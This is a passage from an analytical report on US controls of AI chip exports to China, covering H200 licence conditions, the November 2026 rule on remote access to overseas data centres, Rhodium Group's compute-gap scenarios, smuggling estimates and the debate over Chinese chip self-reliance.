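This rule does count memory bandwidth. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. But the bandwidth limit is more than 60 percent above the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second. Within a year, the government had gone from requiring a licence for the H20 because of its bandwidth to considering sales of the H200, which has a fifth more bandwidth and 6.7 times the arithmetic speed.

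The rule caps the total number of chips of a given model shipped to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

Some conditions concern who uses the chips after delivery. Applicants must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The buyer must screen its customers and limit the computing services it provides, including "AI model training and inference". The bureau thus used a supply licence to control access, but only to chips sold under such licences.

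The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that anyone can enforce these conditions in China. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the maximum allowed exports would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. Inference capacity would rise even more because of the H200's memory. According to IAPS, 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March. At Wccftech's figure of 1.4 agents per H200, those chips could run about 390,000 copies of an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

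The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from "strict exclusion" to "managed access". For inference, managing access is harder than counting deliveries, because the bureau can compare shipments with a cap but needs the operator's cooperation to find out who sends requests to a data centre in China.

### Did Chinese developers run short?

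If the chips already in China had been enough, Chinese developers would have had little reason to pay for more. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API because it lacked server capacity. The shortage followed a sudden surge of users, so it may have been due to poor planning as much as export controls.

Company leaders have since described a longer-lasting shortage. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, testified in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Feith supports tighter controls, and the companies have an interest in blaming their problems on a chip shortage. Their statements also cover training and inference together, so they do not show how many customers' requests went unanswered.

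The prices Chinese companies paid are better evidence. Smugglers' prices for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to the Financial Times report cited earlier. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in nearby countries. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh names smuggled and rented chips as two of the three main American resources behind China's recent progress. The third was the output of American models, which Chinese developers used as training data. After Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November, The Information ran a headline saying Chinese AI companies faced a "dire future".

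Other evidence suggests that the shortage was not crippling. Moonshot kept releasing new models and charged half as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. A company with far more customers than it could serve would normally raise its price, although Moonshot may have wanted to win customers from its rivals. Publishing the weights also lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so a developer's servers may be full while other Chinese companies have spare capacity.

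An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argues that chips no longer hold China back very much, because developers can run a trained model on less advanced hardware if they have enough of it, and Chinese chipmakers increasingly design for this. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3 on non-Nvidia GPUs fit that argument, but they do not show how many such chips are in service.

Chinese companies probably wanted substantially more computing in 2026 than they had, but the evidence does not show how much of it they needed to serve customers. A developer short of computing can keep serving customers by postponing research, and outsiders would then see a later or weaker model rather than limits on use.

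### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies that could not import H100s could legally rent them abroad. The bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this freedom. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Computing is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in total.

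The official explanation was about training. The rule, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the restrictions will make it harder for these companies "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). But the threshold applies regardless of use, so it limits inference too.

Because TPP measures only arithmetic, the threshold allows very different amounts of memory depending on the chip.

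| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Their combined memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 192 TB |
| H100 | 15,832 | about 760 | 61 TB |
| H200 | 15,832 | about 760 | 107 TB |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 56 TB |

At the benchmark rates reported by Wccftech, 760 H200s would run about 1,060 agents. The GB300's TPP is at least as high as the GB200's, so the threshold allows at most 300 GB300s, which could run up to about 17,000 agents. A limit on arithmetic performance therefore allows much more inference on new chips than on old ones, although it treats them as equal for training.

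Either amount is tiny compared with what a large AI company uses, but it is ample for some fixed tasks. Three servers with 24 chips would be enough to develop the browser attacks described in the last section. The threshold also exceeds 430 H100e, the lowest estimate of what the Navier–Stokes proof needed. The rule can therefore do much more for the relative aim than for the absolute one.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule adds up the computing at "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, run separate copies of its model on them and send each request to whichever had room. This would be much less useful for pre-training. It is unclear whether such an arrangement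 would make the data centres linked, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on how the rule adds up computing across their sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diverting chips to other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the shipment, but the separate limit on serving Chinese customers still appears to apply to them. The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommenders, apparently the systems that choose which posts, videos or products to show people. Running these systems is inference, but it adds little to a country's ability to develop frontier AI. The new limit on data centres does not cover HBM, which has its own licence requirement.

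### Reaching installed chips through new ones

An export licence normally covers a shipment, so a licensing rule would not obviously apply to a chip that reached Malaysia two years ago. The November rule addresses this by treating some changes of use as transfers. An operator that starts to give Chinese companies more than the threshold may need a licence, even if the chips have not moved and the operator took no part in the original purchase.

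Data centres that already provided that much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat matters to an operator that wants to keep its share of a market growing 2.5-fold a year, because it will soon need more chips. An operator that plans only to run its present chips until they break has much less to lose, although breaking export rules may bring other penalties.

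Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Companies had relied on the bureau's opinions from 2009 and 2014, so some may argue that the government is applying the new policy to arrangements that were legal at the time. Enforcement may depend partly on whether the operators think they could win such a case.

Companies began reacting before the deadline. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that servers already on order could not be delivered. Banks suspended loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants reportedly tried to sell their Nvidia chips.

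The halted deliveries reduce the flow of chips. The attempted sales affect who uses the existing stock. A chip that an operator sells to an American cloud company no longer serves the Chinese tenant, but it stays in the world total. If the operator smuggled the chip into China instead, the rule would have moved it beyond the reach of any access control. The rule's effect on inference will depend partly on whether operators more often sell their chips or smuggle them.

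The rule cannot cut off chips that Chinese companies own and run in China, including smuggled ones. It also does not stop people abroad from using data centres in the United States, since no chip leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills that American Action Forum describes, would give the government clearer authority over remote use.

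The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on the export of model weights that could have mattered for inference. The practical change may be small, because the government had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Rhodium's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the combined effect of supply and access controls. It compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

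In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing from the large American cloud providers. In the other, the United States stops unapproved remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. These restrictions widen the gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. The results for 2030 depend on how fast China expands its own chip production.

| | Deals with China | Strict enforcement |
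|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7x | 12x |
| 2030, weak growth in Chinese production | 5x | 17x |
| 2030, strong growth in Chinese production | 3x | 5x |

A rough calculation separates the effects on stock and flow in 2027. It assumes that the American stock of computing is six times the Chinese stock when the year begins and grows 2.5-fold during the year. If strict enforcement widens the gap to twelvefold by the end of the year, Chinese firms would have 25 percent more computing than at the start. With a sevenfold gap, they would have 114 percent more. Strict enforcement would therefore reduce their year-end stock by an amount equal to 89 percent of what they had at the beginning of the year.

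If a fifth of their initial computing came from chips rented abroad and they lost all of it, that loss would explain less than a quarter of the difference between the scenarios. The rest would come from chips they did not get to buy or rent during the year. Even if half of their initial computing had come from abroad, losing it would explain only 56 percent of the difference.

By 2030, the chips in use today will matter much less. If the American stock doubled every year from 2027 to 2030, it would grow eightfold. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms' computing power would grow about 5.6-fold with weak domestic production and 19-fold with strong production. In either case, more than four fifths of their 2030 computing power would have been added since 2027. Controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment would then affect the gap more than the H20s and H800s that China bought before 2026.

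The figures also show that strict enforcement has less effect when Chinese factories produce more. If the American stock is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with 71 percent less computing in 2030 when domestic production is weak, but only 40 percent less when it is strong. These figures compare total computing, and the gap in inference could be wider if American companies have more of the newest systems.

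Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. The November rule is a sign of divided control. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau has to administer it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

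### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

The most common objection to stricter controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have encouraged China to develop its own chips and to find methods that need less hardware, but concedes that the controls bought the United States time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue for selling China more chips on the related ground that the United States has leverage over China if China depends on American computing.

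By Rhodium's numbers, the effect of strict enforcement depends on how Chinese chip production responds. If strict enforcement caused production to grow strongly when it would otherwise have been weak, the United States would have a much larger lead in computing in 2027. But its lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and China would have less need for American chips. If Chinese production grows at the same rate whatever the United States does, strict enforcement widens the lead in both years.

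The history of the H20 partly supports the second possibility. When the United States offered to resume sales in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying. Beijing was evidently willing to give up some inference capacity to help its own chip industry, even when American chips were available. Foreign restrictions may still have made that policy more urgent, so the episode cannot show how fast the industry would have grown without the restrictions.

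Supporters of controls also reply that Chinese production is starting from too low a level. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia's would grow faster. The Council called these assumptions very aggressive, but the one for 2025 matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's sales. Feith's testimony cites lower estimates for 2026, which put Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total of 6.89 million.

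These comparisons weaken the argument in The Washington Times that large numbers of ordinary chips can replace better ones for inference, because China has too few chips as well as worse ones. But they weaken it only if the controls aim to limit China's capacity relative to others'. Four million Huawei chips could still run a great many agents, even if Nvidia's customers could run fifty times as many.

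The value of the time gained through controls depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether models that build their own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or continue the gradual progress of recent years. If the advantage would be decisive, a twelvefold lead in 2027 could matter more than any gap in 2030. If progress stays gradual, a policy that widens the gap for two years and strengthens Chinese chipmakers afterwards looks less attractive.

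### Can governments enforce the limits?

Smuggling has been extensive. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. Some of the chips are newer and more powerful than the H100, so the total in H100 equivalents may be higher.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap can have an innocent cause, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes next. The figures also include ordinary servers that need no licence. But the average server that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that these servers contained AI chips. Nanos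 and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain, bases its larger estimate partly on private sources, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Supporters of controls see these figures as a reason to enforce the rules better, since a limit that raises prices and reduces deliveries can work without stopping every shipment. In late November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to its list of restricted companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Rhodium Group argues that even if the United States pursues deals with China, it needs to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. Otherwise Chinese companies can get the same computing without accepting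 the terms.

Remote access is also hard to control because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a Chinese company may rent through a front company elsewhere. American Action Forum adds that allies do not apply the controls consistently. Large customers are easier to find because they use many chips for months and pay large bills, so the access rule is more likely to work against a national AI company than against a small group.

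Small shipments are also more useful for running models than for training them. Three smuggled H100 servers are enough to run a copy of Kimi K3, but for a frontier pre-training run the buyer would have to connect servers from many such shipments.
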